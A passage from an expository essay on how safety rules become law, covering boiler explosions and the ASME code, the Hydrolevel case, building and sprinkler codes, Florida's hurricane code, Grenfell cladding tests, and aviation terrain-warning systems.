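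The American Boiler Manufacturers' Association, founded in 1889, agreed on standards for materials and then campaigned for inspection laws in several states during the 1890s. Edward Meier, a manufacturer who took part in the campaign, writes in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903) that each attempt failed, with legislators always concluding that inspection would be a hardship for the people who made and bought portable boilers for farms and oil wells. He complains that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently". He counted 157 reported explosions in cities and towns between 1886 and 1896, and 1,985 in the countryside, though the cities used far more steam power.

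Respectable makers had a commercial reason to want a common standard, because it would stop competitors from undercutting them with thinner plate. Owners of cheap boilers would have paid for it, and their representatives sat in the state legislatures. The association fell back on what Meier calls an educational campaign. In 1898 it adopted uniform boiler specifications that were voluntary for its members.

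Meier also learned from an 1892 bill that his own side had helped to defeat. In it, Senator Frye proposed new federal rules for marine boilers. Engineers had drafted the rules in private, apparently copying British ones, without consulting plate makers, boiler builders or shipowners. The bill ignored established practice on the western rivers and lakes and would have taken much of the country's shipping out of service, so people who wanted reform had to oppose it. When Meier's association tried again in 1903, it asked for an expert commission "representing all interests involved".

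### The Grover factory explosion

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion brought down part of the four-storey building, and a fire fed by gas and naphtha killed many of the people trapped in the wreckage. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports 58 dead and 117 injured. It appeared in The Locomotive, the magazine of the Hartford company, which had insured the boiler.

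Later accounts disagree on the number injured and the date. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and the Associated Press's centenary report (2005) both give 150 injured. Fitch's 175 injured includes the 58 who died, so it agrees with The Locomotive. *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), dates the explosion to 10 March. But the insurer's report, written within weeks, places it on a Monday, and 10 March 1905 was a Friday.

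Hartford's inspectors had examined the boiler throughout its life. They tested it under water pressure at the maker's shop in 1891. An inspector who went inside it on 28 December 1904 found no defects, and the factory apparently did not use it again until the day before it exploded. Investigators found its fusible plug intact. The plug, developed from the alloy devices used on steamboats, would have melted if the water had run low, which was evidence against the usual explanation of low water and a careless engineer.

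The cause was probably a crack in the seam. The boiler was a cylinder of rolled plates whose edges overlapped and were riveted together, a design called a lap joint. An overlapping shell is not a perfect circle, so steam pressure bends the plate slightly at the joint each time the boiler heats up. Over the years, a hidden crack can form between the two layers and spread along the seam without leaking. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney declined to charge anybody and said that the person morally responsible was whoever had invented the lap joint.

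The experts were all inspectors, for the state or for insurers, so it suited them to say the crack was impossible to find. But the danger they described was already known. Factories could avoid it by using boilers with butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips, so the shell stays round. The 1904 inspection met the standards of the time and still missed the crack. The remedy was to change how manufacturers built boilers, and no insurer had the power to do that across the whole trade.

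A commenter on the railway forum that reprints The Locomotive's report argues that the lap joint was blamed for failures caused by bad workmanship. He says makers weakened the plate by punching rivet holes instead of drilling them, and that small lap-joint boilers with drilled holes were safe. He suspects that inspectors favoured the butt joint because they could recognise it at a glance but could not tell how the holes had been made. A forum post is weak evidence, but the suggestion is plausible. If he is right, the rule excluded some sound boilers so that inspectors could check compliance.

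### From the Massachusetts rules to a national code

According to ASME's history, no state had a legal code for boilers before the disaster. Massachusetts already required the fusible plug and employed boiler inspectors, but it had no detailed rules for building boilers. In December 1906 another boiler exploded, at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts (Thomson 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*). The state legislated in 1907 and appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Thomson credits ASME with convening the board, but according to ASME's history, the state did.

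Boiler makers had agreed on specifications seven years before the Grover shoe factory disaster, and engineers already knew that lap joints cracked. The disaster changed the politics in Massachusetts, and a shoe factory in the middle of a city had none of the defenders that farm boilers had.

A law in one state created a problem for manufacturers who sold across the country, because every other state could write different rules. In 1911 Meier, by then president of ASME and the Heine Boiler Company, proposed that the society write a single code. John A. Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. According to Invention & Technology, the committee worked with manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups, much as Meier had wanted for marine boilers eight years earlier.

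The society published the 1914 edition in 1915. ASME describes it as a single book of 114 small pages. It defined the maximum allowable working pressure, the least distance between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of relief valves, and it limited cast-iron headers to 160 pounds per square inch. The basic calculation for a riveted shell rearranges the hoop-stress formula and adds two terms:

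working pressure = (tensile strength × thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the seam as a fraction of that of solid plate. The Grover boiler was 72 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If the steel broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch, the seam kept 70% of that strength and the safety factor was five, the allowable pressure would be 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.7 ÷ (36 × 5), or about 80 pounds per square inch.

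That answer is right only if the seam is sound, because a hidden crack lowers the real joint efficiency without changing the calculation. The code therefore needed rules about the type of joint as well as its strength, and it eventually prohibited lap seams. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, attributes the ban to the slow growth of the cracks. It warns hobbyists that a boiler from 1902 isn't safe merely because it has lasted.

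Each state or city had to adopt the ASME code separately, and inspectors in one place had to trust boilers approved elsewhere. In 1919 the chief boiler inspectors of several jurisdictions formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to help them accept each other's inspections. Its members enforce the law in their own jurisdictions.

By 1982, 46 states had adopted the ASME code. South Carolina held out the longest. According to the National Board's bulletin, legislators there introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and 19 died in committee. The main opponents were the businesses that used the equipment, and state senate rules let a single member hold up a bill. Campaigners also had no accident statistics to show legislators, because without a boiler law nobody had to report accidents.

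The twentieth bill passed in 2005, after its supporters dropped pressure vessels (tanks that hold pressure but make no steam) from it and finally met the people who had been blocking it. In March, while the House was considering the bill, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator named Tommy Jarvis. His family lobbied the governor, who let the bill become law without signing it. The law exempts boilers on farms from its inspection requirements. Farm boilers were also one reason Meier's bills failed more than a century earlier.

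### How the stamp works

A company that wants to make boilers under the code must first show ASME that it can follow the rules and control quality. It then designs each boiler using the code's formulas and permitted materials. An authorised inspector, who works for an insurer or a government, not the manufacturer, checks the design and material records, watches important stages of construction and witnesses the final hydrostatic test. If the boiler passes, the manufacturer stamps it with the ASME mark. The manufacturer and the inspector sign a report, and the manufacturer registers the boiler with the National Board so that inspectors can look up its history decades later.

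State law makes these steps compulsory. In South Carolina, a new boiler must comply with the ASME code or another nationally recognised code, carry the appropriate mark and be registered with the National Board. An owner who wants an unusual design can apply for a special permit by showing that it would be equally safe. The state accepts the most recent edition of the ASME code, so ASME's committees can change what South Carolina accepts without a new vote in the legislature.

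Inspection continues after installation, and insurers do much of it. South Carolina allows "special inspectors" to examine the boilers that their companies insure or operate. They must pass an examination or hold an equivalent certificate, and the state doesn't pay them. An insurer has a reason to inspect carefully because it must pay the claim if a boiler blows up. Under the steamboat law of 1838, owners paid the men who certified their boilers, and those inspectors lost nothing when a boiler they had passed blew up.

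The code has grown with the technology. By 2001 it filled more than 16,000 pages, and ASME now issues a new edition every two years. Between editions the committees publish "code cases", which permit materials and methods that the existing rules don't cover. More than 800 volunteers maintain the code, including metallurgists, chemists and civil engineers. Many work for companies that make, insure or use the equipment, because those companies employ most of the people who understand it.

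### Did the code make boilers safer?

American boilers became much safer, though it's hard to say how much the code contributed. Meier counted an average of about 195 reported explosions a year between 1886 and 1896. A chart that Thomson reproduces shows the national explosion rate falling to almost zero by about 1970, even though power stations were using far higher steam pressures. Thomson credits better operating controls, better steel, reliable welding, new ways to find cracks inside metal, and a proper understanding of how metal fractures. Several of these would have reduced explosions without any law. The code probably helped to spread them, since manufacturers in adopting states had to follow current rules even if they didn't keep up with the research.

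Because states adopted the code at different times over ninety years, it should allow a better test than the one Langlois and colleagues ran on steamboats, where Congress changed the rules everywhere at once. Researchers could compare explosion rates in states that had adopted the code with rates in states that had not, whereas a national chart combines the two groups. One obstacle is that states without a law, such as South Carolina, often had no reliable count of accidents either.

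The change took time because construction rules mainly affect new boilers, and old ones can stay in use for decades. In December 1910, about two years after Massachusetts published its rules, a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded and killed 17 people (US Deadly Events, *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*).

According to Fressoz, the United States had about twelve times as many deaths per boiler as Britain between 1882 and 1892. Another comparison puts deaths from boiler explosions in 1905 at 383 in the United States and 14 in Britain. It is a weaker guide, because its original source is unclear and the totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. The Grover explosion alone would account for 58 of the American deaths. Fitch also thought that Americans suffered more boiler casualties than the English, and blamed the national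 habit of "hustle", but he gave no figures.

*Maintaining Boilers for Safety*, a trade article in ACHR News, reports more than 21,000 boiler and pressure vessel accidents in the United States since 1990. That total can't be compared with Hartford's count of explosions because it includes pressure vessels and accidents of every kind.

### Hydrolevel and the abuse of a code

A company's standing with its customers can depend on how a committee interprets one sentence of the code. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case in which committee members had exploited this. The case concerned low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel to a heating boiler when the water falls too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. In the mid-1960s a small firm, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff with a time delay, and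 in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed it. As usual, ASME passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write. Because he treated his reply as an "unofficial communication", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy, and it went out on the society's stationery.

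The reply said that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But the code required only that the fuel stop by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which a manufacturer could ensure by mounting a delayed cutoff a little higher. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff still used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

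Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the main boiler committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the same letter confirmed the intent of the first reply, and customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, missed James's part in the original letter and praised his conduct. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued and, before the trial, sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

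The jury found against ASME, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Five of the six justices in the majority held that an organisation is liable under antitrust law when its agents misuse the authority it appears to give them, even if they act only for their own employers. They reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive not to look into what its agents did, and that only ASME could prevent such abuse across all its committees. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result because the jury had found that ASME endorsed what its members did, but he rejected the broader rule.

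The three dissenters worried about the cost to a nonprofit body that relies on volunteers. ASME was receiving 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code, and one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to triple damages. The threat of such awards could make a standards body slower or less willing to interpret its code. But a handful of people had given that answer in private, and it had helped to ruin a company.

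Engineers have mostly treated the case as a lesson about conflicts of interest. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that people with a commercial stake may properly sit on standards committees if the committee is balanced and everybody discloses their interests. The subcommittee's ordinary members might have caught the fault in Hardin's reply, but the procedure let him send it without asking them. The Court left room for committees to make unwelcome decisions, noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds.

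## Which building practices became law, and which did not?

Cities regulated buildings centuries before anyone regulated boilers, and building codes cover far more, including wiring, plumbing, stairs and the strength of walls. Some of these rules became law within weeks of a disaster. Others had the support of the same experts and went through the same committees, but most legislatures rejected them.

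### Three fires and an earthquake

Londoners knew long before 1666 that brick houses burned less readily than timber ones. A royal proclamation of 1605 ordered builders to use brick or stone for the fronts of new houses, and later kings repeated the order. Builders mostly kept using timber, which was cheaper. The fire of September 1666 destroyed about 13,200 houses, and Parliament passed the Rebuilding Act five months later. The Act required outside walls of brick or stone, sorted houses into four classes, and fixed the height and wall thickness for each. The City appointed surveyors to enforce it. The fire had cleared most of the land inside the old walls, so a rule for new houses soon covered nearly every house there.

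American cities wrote similar rules after their own fires. Chicago banned wooden buildings from its centre after the fire of 1871. In February 1904 a fire destroyed about 1,500 buildings in Baltimore, and the following year the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, published a model building code, which cities adopted at different times. Its main precautions, such as fire-resistant walls, had been familiar since at least the Chicago fire 34 years earlier. Like the boiler insurers, the underwriters had money at stake, and they later graded each city's fire defences, which affected what property owners paid for insurance.

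Automatic sprinklers were in use for about thirty years before New York's factory laws required them. New England textile mills were installing them by the 1880s, encouraged by their insurers. The Triangle Waist Company's blouse factory, on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in Manhattan, had none when it caught fire on 25 March 1911. The fire killed 146 workers. One of the two stairway doors on the ninth floor was locked, and the fire escape collapsed under the people on it. State law already forbade factories to lock their doors during working hours, but a jury acquitted the owners after their lawyer argued that they hadn't known the door was locked. From 1912 the legislature required fire drills, and sprinklers in tall, crowded factories. Soon afterwards it limited the number of workers on each floor according to the floor's exits. Inspectors could check these rules before a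 fire, without having to prove what an owner knew.

California moved faster after an earthquake struck Long Beach on 10 March 1933 and killed about 120 people. The earthquake wrecked many schools, but they were almost empty because it struck just before six in the evening. One month later, the governor signed the Field Act, which put the state in charge of checking the design of public schools and had inspectors follow their construction. Engineers already knew how to design for earthquakes. The 1927 Uniform Building Code, a model code used in the western states, included an optional appendix that told designers to allow for a sideways force of up to about a tenth of a building's weight.

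No school built under the Field Act has collapsed in an earthquake. The absence of deaths in these schools is weaker evidence that the law worked, because several of California's worst earthquakes since it passed happened at night or in the early morning, when schools were empty.

These four cases are famous because the laws passed, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to a code. They suggest that disasters mostly sped up the adoption of rules that experts had already worked out. In London and California, legislators could adapt an existing text or a long-standing order.

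### How a model code becomes local law

Most American building codes are now based on those of the International Code Council, the private body that wrote the code Philadelphia adopted. The Council revises its codes every three years. Anybody may propose a change, committees hold public hearings, and the members vote. ProPublica's *Fire Fight* describes the membership as a mix of industry representatives, fire officials and building inspectors. Companies and trade associations can argue for or against a change, but the Council's rules reserve the final vote for governmental members, who are mostly officials who enforce codes.

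They get another chance when the code reaches the states, which can adopt the new edition, amend it, keep an old one or adopt none at all. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the industry's main lobby, records these choices for houses. According to NAHB's *Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019), Ohio had just adopted the 2018 edition of the residential code, while Indiana still used the 2003 edition and Texas the 2000 one. According to Indiana Public Media's *States are changing fire codes to make housing cheaper* (2026), 16 states have no statewide building code, and their cities and counties decide for themselves.

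States also differ in how far they let cities go beyond the state code. New York's code sets a minimum that local governments may exceed. Alabama forbids its cities to require sprinklers in houses. Montana lets cities adopt a limited wildfire code that the state has approved in advance, but they can't add protections of their own, according to Headwaters Economics' *Tracking Western States' Diverse Approaches to Wildfire Building Codes*.

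Legislatures can also remove rules, and many now want to because housing is expensive. Their main target is the requirement for a second staircase in small apartment buildings. Seven states passed laws in 2025 to study or allow buildings with a single stairway, which take up less land and leave more room for apartments. Connecticut, however, repealed its 2024 single-stairway law after fire officials objected.

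The evidence on single stairways is better than the evidence on many older rules. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which has lobbied to allow single-stairway buildings, counted every fire death over 12 years in New York City and Seattle, where they have long been legal. In New York it identified 4,440 modern single-stairway buildings and found about five deaths per million occupant-years, the same as in other housing. These buildings generally had sprinklers, self-closing doors and protected stairs, so the finding doesn't apply to buildings without them. The firefighters' union objects that once crews take over the only stairwell, residents can no longer use it to leave. It cites a Manhattan fire in May 2026 that killed three people in a building with one stairway. California's fire marshal concluded this year that sprinklers and smoke detectors "do not fully substitute" for a second stairwell.

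This year Indiana's legislature went beyond stairs and barred state and local governments from requiring arc-fault interrupters in certain homes. These devices cut the power when they detect sparking in damaged wiring, before it can start a fire inside a wall. The state's builders said local rules accounted for 24% of the cost of a new home.

### Why old buildings are usually exempt

Most building rules apply only to new construction and major alterations, mainly because of cost. A builder can run sprinkler pipes through an open frame in a day or two, but adding them later means opening up finished ceilings. Existing owners are also voters, and they may object to paying for changes to a house that was legal when they bought it, whereas new houses have no residents yet to object.

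California's Field Act covered new schools but exempted existing ones, leaving thousands of older classrooms in use. The legislature passed another law in 1939 to deal with the older buildings, but local officials did little about it, and the state set firm deadlines for repairing or closing them only in the late 1960s.

Some codes impose new requirements when owners make repairs. In parts of California with high wildfire risk, an owner who replaces more than half of a roof within a year must use fire-resistant materials. But Baylis and Boomhower (2021) point out in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* that officials mostly enforced these rules when a house was new and made little effort to check existing ones. Their cost-benefit model suggests that a full retrofit makes economic sense only where the fire hazard is extreme.

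Because of the exemption, each year of delay in passing a rule adds houses that will probably never get the required feature. Shane Ray, a former South Carolina fire marshal, told ProPublica that if a town builds 1,000 houses a year and a rule takes five years to pass, 5,000 houses go without the protection.

### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992. It destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about 100,000 more and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. Miami-Dade County had used a building code since the 1950s, but construction practices and enforcement had deteriorated over the twenty years before the storm.

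The state responded with the Florida Building Code, which it adopted in 2001 for all new homes. Much of the code deals with wind. Strong wind lifts a roof as it passes over, and if it breaks a window, air rushes in and pushes the roof up from below. The code therefore required stronger connections between roofs and walls, and shutters or impact-resistant windows in the most exposed areas.

Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used insurance payouts to test whether Florida's statewide code worked. Their data came from the Insurance Services Office, which collects statistics for insurers, and covered about an eighth of Florida's homes from 2001 to 2010, with 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion. They grouped homes by postal code and decade of construction, then compared losses on older and newer homes, allowing for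 the speed and duration of the wind in each area. Florida had 18 tropical cyclones in those ten years, including seven hurricanes that made landfall.

They estimated the effect in two ways, which *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) explains for general readers. Homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones. They were also less likely to have a claim, and counting both effects, the reduction was 72%. If the effects multiply, newer homes had claims about 40% less often, since 0.47 × 0.6 is roughly 0.28.

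The code added about $1.66 per square foot to the cost of a new home, or $3,254 for one of average size. The 2018 paper estimates that the code saves $6 for every extra dollar spent and pays for itself in about eight years. A 2017 draft estimated a saving of only $2.37 per dollar over fifty years, and a later summary by the same researchers gives a range of $2.67 to $7.93, depending on the sample of losses.

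Much of the difference probably depends on how the calculation values future savings. A payback of eight years means that the code saves about an eighth of its cost each year. Over fifty years, the savings total a little more than six times the cost if a dollar saved in the fiftieth year counts as much as one spent today. If future savings are discounted at 3% a year, the ratio drops to about 3.2, and at 5% to about 2.3. The code saves more than it costs in all three cases, but "six to one" is near the generous end of the range.

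There are other reasons for caution. A house built in 2003 had an almost new roof when the hurricanes of 2004 arrived, so comparing houses by decade of construction can't easily separate the code's effect from the effect of age. Ten years was also too short to include many of the extreme winds the code is designed for. The cost figures came from the Shimberg Center and Applied Research Associates' *Florida Building Code Cost and Loss Reduction Benefit Comparison Study* (2002), which the state commissioned before the code took effect. On the most exposed coasts, impact-resistant glass, the more expensive protection, barely paid for itself under some assumptions and did not under others.

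Most of the other evidence on wind relies on models. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the property-data company CoreLogic credited the code with lower losses among newer homes (Insurance Journal, *Florida Building Codes Made a Big Difference for Newer Homes in Ian*, 2022), but its loss figures were computer estimates. The national study, FEMA's *Building Codes Save* (2020), simulated the damage avoided and left out builders' compliance costs.

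California's wildfire codes provide a better test of whether newer houses survive because of the law or because they are newer. Baylis and Boomhower collected records of almost every American home exposed to a wildfire between 2000 and 2020, including those that survived. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, where conditions were nearly identical. A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a 40% reduction.

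The improvement appeared abruptly, in houses built just after California tightened its code. Newer houses had no such advantage in western states without wildfire codes, or in the parts of California that the rules didn't cover. If age alone explained the improvement, newer houses would have done better in those places too. Several of those states also had programmes encouraging owners to protect their homes voluntarily, which did not produce a similar effect. Baylis and Boomhower's 2026 version, in the Journal of Political Economy, reaches the same conclusion about the codes.

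They also found that a house is about 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn if a neighbour less than ten metres away has built to the code, because fire spreads from one house to the next. An owner deciding alone has no reason to count the benefit to neighbours, which is an argument for a mandate even if every owner judges their own risk correctly.

### Why most states refused home sprinklers

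Sprinklers have been common in American commercial buildings since the 1950s and in hotels and apartment blocks since the 1990s. Each sprinkler head opens when the air around it gets hot enough, so usually only the one or two nearest the fire release water. In September 2008 the International Code Council's members voted by 1,282 to 470 to require sprinklers in new houses, starting with the 2009 edition of its residential code.

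Their case rested partly on changes in construction. Open floor plans and composite wood beams are cheaper, but they let a fire grow faster. An engineer at Underwriters Laboratories, which burns test rooms to study this, told ProPublica that people had about 17 minutes in the 1970s before everything in a room ignited, and now have three or four.

By July 2019, 46 states had removed the fire sprinkler requirement for one- and two-family homes, according to NAHB's count. About half of them passed a law against it, and the others deleted it while adopting the rest of the code. In 26 of the 46, cities couldn't impose it either. Massachusetts and New York kept it only for very large or tall houses, and only California and Maryland kept it in full.

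#### The evidence on fire deaths

The National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire standards and receives some funding from sprinkler makers, estimated in 2013 that the death rate was 82% lower in homes with sprinklers. The figure is an estimate because many fire departments don't report their fires. Scottsdale, Arizona, has required home sprinklers since 1986 and credited them with saving 13 lives by 2001. Prince George's County, Maryland, which has required them since 1992, told ProPublica that nobody had died in a fire in a house with sprinklers, while at least 55 people had died in houses without them.

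The Prince George's comparison overstates the benefit of sprinklers, because houses with sprinklers there are mostly newer, and newer houses have fewer fatal fires for other reasons, including better wiring and smoke alarms. Builders understate it when they point out that Maryland's fire deaths haven't fallen much since the state began requiring sprinklers, as the Home Builders Association of Delaware did in a recent letter reported in WBOC's *Dover’s new fire sprinkler requirement sparks pushback over housing costs*. The rule applies only to new homes, and most people in Maryland still live in older ones, so even perfect sprinklers would barely have changed the state's total.

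#### The cost

Estimates of the cost of home fire sprinklers differ by more than a factor of five. Fire officials usually say $4,000 to $5,000 for an average house. A housing charity in Dover, Delaware, estimates $8,000 to $10,000. New York's builders claim $20,000 to $30,000, based on a report that used an online construction calculator, according to Newsday's *Long Island builders fight potential NY fire sprinkler rule* (2025).

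By a rough calculation, whether the sprinkler rule is worthwhile depends on which cost figure is right. Fires in one- and two-family homes killed an estimated 2,155 people in 2006. The country had about 85 million such homes, so roughly 25 people died for every million homes that year. If sprinklers prevent 82% of these deaths, installing them in a million homes would save about 1,040 lives over fifty years. Each life saved would cost about $4.3 million if sprinklers cost $4,500 a home, and about $24 million if they cost $25,000. American regulators tend to value preventing a death at around $10 million, so the rule is easily justified at the lower price but not at the higher one.

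Both figures are too favourable to sprinklers in one respect, because new houses are safer than average even without them. If the risk in a new house is a third of the average, the lower figure rises to about $13 million. But the calculation leaves out injuries, property damage and the risk to firefighters, and counting these would strengthen the case for sprinklers. In Scottsdale, the average fire did about $3,500 of damage in buildings with sprinklers and $45,000 in those without.

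So builders had a reasonable case about cost, but some of the numbers they used were less reasonable. South Carolina's builders told legislators that sprinklers would price 17,000 families out of the market in a year. A university economist who belonged to the builders' association had calculated the figure at their request. The legislators' letter citing it mentioned neither his membership nor the request. The economist stands by the figure.

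#### The lobbying

South Carolina, which had just passed its first boiler law, fought over sprinklers for several years. In February 2010 the state's building code council voted to require them. That April the House voted 89 to 19 for a bill to block the rule and reject the council's whole three-year update. The resulting law kept the state on the 2006 codes until 2012 and required the legislature to approve any later change to the rules for houses. In a video for members, a director of the builders' association credited campaign donations, saying "we won a battle we weren't supposed to win".

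In 2012 the council voted for sprinklers again, by six to three, late in a long meeting after some members had gone home. The fire marshal who had argued for them says the governor's office pushed him to resign, and the council soon reversed its decision. ProPublica obtained emails in which an aide to Governor Nikki Haley checked the names of possible council members with the head of the builders' lobby. Haley's spokeswoman said the appointees were qualified and the governor wanted families to choose for themselves. The lobbyist denied having any special influence.

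Florida's hurricane code added about as much to the price of a house as sprinklers do on the fire officials' estimate, and builders there pay it. The difference probably has more to do with who bears the loss than with price. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted insurers and damaged whole districts in one night, so insurers and homeowners across the state had a reason to want stronger houses. House fires kill a few people at a time, in different towns, and an insurer gains relatively little from preventing any one of them. State Farm discounts premiums by up to 10% for homes with sprinklers, but for most buyers the savings would take many years to cover the cost.

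Smoke detectors were much easier to require by law because they are cheap and an owner can install one in an old house in minutes. After states and cities began requiring them in the 1970s, annual fire deaths fell from about 6,000 to roughly 3,500, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement*, although other changes, such as a decline in smoking, must have contributed. The success of detectors weakened the case for sprinklers because it left fewer deaths for them to prevent.

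Some cities still adopt the rule where their state allows it. Dover's council adopted it in October 2026 with one member opposed, and the mayor said he did not intend to veto it.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the concrete tower in insulation and thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. England's building regulations already required the outer walls of a tall building to resist the spread of fire, and the public Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that these walls did not. Its final report, published in September 2024, examined how the walls came to be built this way, including the roles of the companies that made the materials and the bodies that tested and certified them.

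The regulation itself was a one-sentence performance rule. Builders relied on official guidance, Approved Document B, to meet it, and the guidance was ambiguous. For buildings over 18 metres, it set a standard for the outer surface called Class 0, which measured how flames behave on a material's surface. A panel with aluminium faces could meet that standard even if its core was highly flammable. A separate paragraph restricted combustible insulation and "filler material", but people in the industry disagreed about whether a panel's core counted as filler. In 2001 a government-funded test on panels with a polyethylene core produced a violent fire, and the department in charge neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

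The guidance offered another way to comply. A manufacturer could build a full-size section of wall more than eight metres high and light a large wooden fire in an opening at the bottom, to imitate flames coming out of a window. Instruments recorded the temperature at two heights, and the wall failed if the temperature at the upper one stayed more than 600°C above that of the surrounding air for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. A pass applied only to the exact combination of materials in that wall, because changing the panel or the size of a gap can change how the whole wall burns.

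Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell, failed this test in early 2014. It tried again a few months later with magnesium oxide boards, which don't burn, placed near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that Celotex left the boards out of its marketing and presented the product as suitable for Grenfell although it "knew that was not the case". The inquiry also found that staff at the testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had gone along with the deception. Celotex responded that it had since reviewed and improved its approach to marketing.

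Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, relied for years on a single successful test from 2005. That test was of one wall design, but Kingspan sold the insulation for tall buildings in general. It also changed how it made the foam, and walls containing the new version did badly in later tests.

Arconic, the maker of the panels, sold them to be riveted flat to the wall or folded into shallow trays called cassettes, which look neater. In tests from 2004 onwards, the cassettes burned much more severely than the riveted panels. Arconic did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products, and the Board's 2008 certificate did not distinguish between the two forms. Grenfell had the cassettes, and the inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were.

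Architects, contractors and local building inspectors mostly read certificates and brochures, and few looked at the test reports. The full-scale test could detect a dangerous wall, and it did so when Celotex first used it. But the manufacturer paid the laboratory, chose which wall to test and when to try again, and showed buyers only the result it wanted to advertise.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. Like the ban on lap joints, the rule may exclude some sound designs, but inspectors can easily check compliance. It did not fix existing towers with dangerous cladding, and their owners were still removing it years after the fire.

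## How did aviation come to require warning devices and software assurance?

Some aircraft safety rules are as easy to check as a ban on combustible cladding. An inspector can see whether an airliner carries a ground-proximity alarm, for example. Software is harder to check, because nobody can tell by looking at a flight computer whether its program will later malfunction. Regulators order airlines to fit particular devices, but for software they mostly examine how the manufacturer wrote and checked it.

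### Alarms for the ground and for other aircraft

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe, and the aircraft hit high ground about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Investigators call this kind of accident controlled flight into terrain, because the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is.

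A device that could warn pilots already existed. In the late 1960s an engineer named Don Bateman began connecting an aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, to logic that sounded an alarm when that height was shrinking dangerously. A few airlines installed his ground-proximity warning system in the early 1970s, but most did not, according to AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners.

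On 24 December, 23 days after the crash, the FAA published a rule requiring the warning system. The rule's text already answers comments on a proposed version, so the agency was probably working on it before Flight 514 crashed. Some commenters worried that a continuous alarm would distract the pilot. The FAA disagreed, because a pilot might take silence to mean that the danger had passed. Under the rule as amended in June 1975, airlines could not fly large turbine-powered aircraft without the system after 1 December 1975. Airlines that had already installed an approved version could keep it until January 1977, even if it fell short of the new standard.

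The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies accidents, credits the device with substantially reducing crashes of this kind but notes its limits. The altimeter measured only the distance straight down, so an aircraft flying level towards a steep mountain got little warning. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. By then Bateman's team was developing a version that compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain ahead. The FAA required the improved system in 2000, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, a report to a joint government and industry safety team, called the system "a stunning success".

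AOPA says the United States used to have an air disaster every year or so and recently went 15 years without a major crash. Warning systems are only part of the reason. After Flight 514 the FAA also changed the rules for approach clearances and set up a system for reporting incidents, and engines and pilot training improved over the same decades.

The collision alarm took much longer to become law. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and engineers began looking for a way to warn crews about other aircraft. One of them, John Morrel, proposed triggering the alarm by the time left before a collision instead of by distance. If two airliners six nautical miles apart fly straight at each other at 450 knots each, they close at 900 knots and have 24 seconds left. A slower pair at the same distance has more time and may need no alarm.

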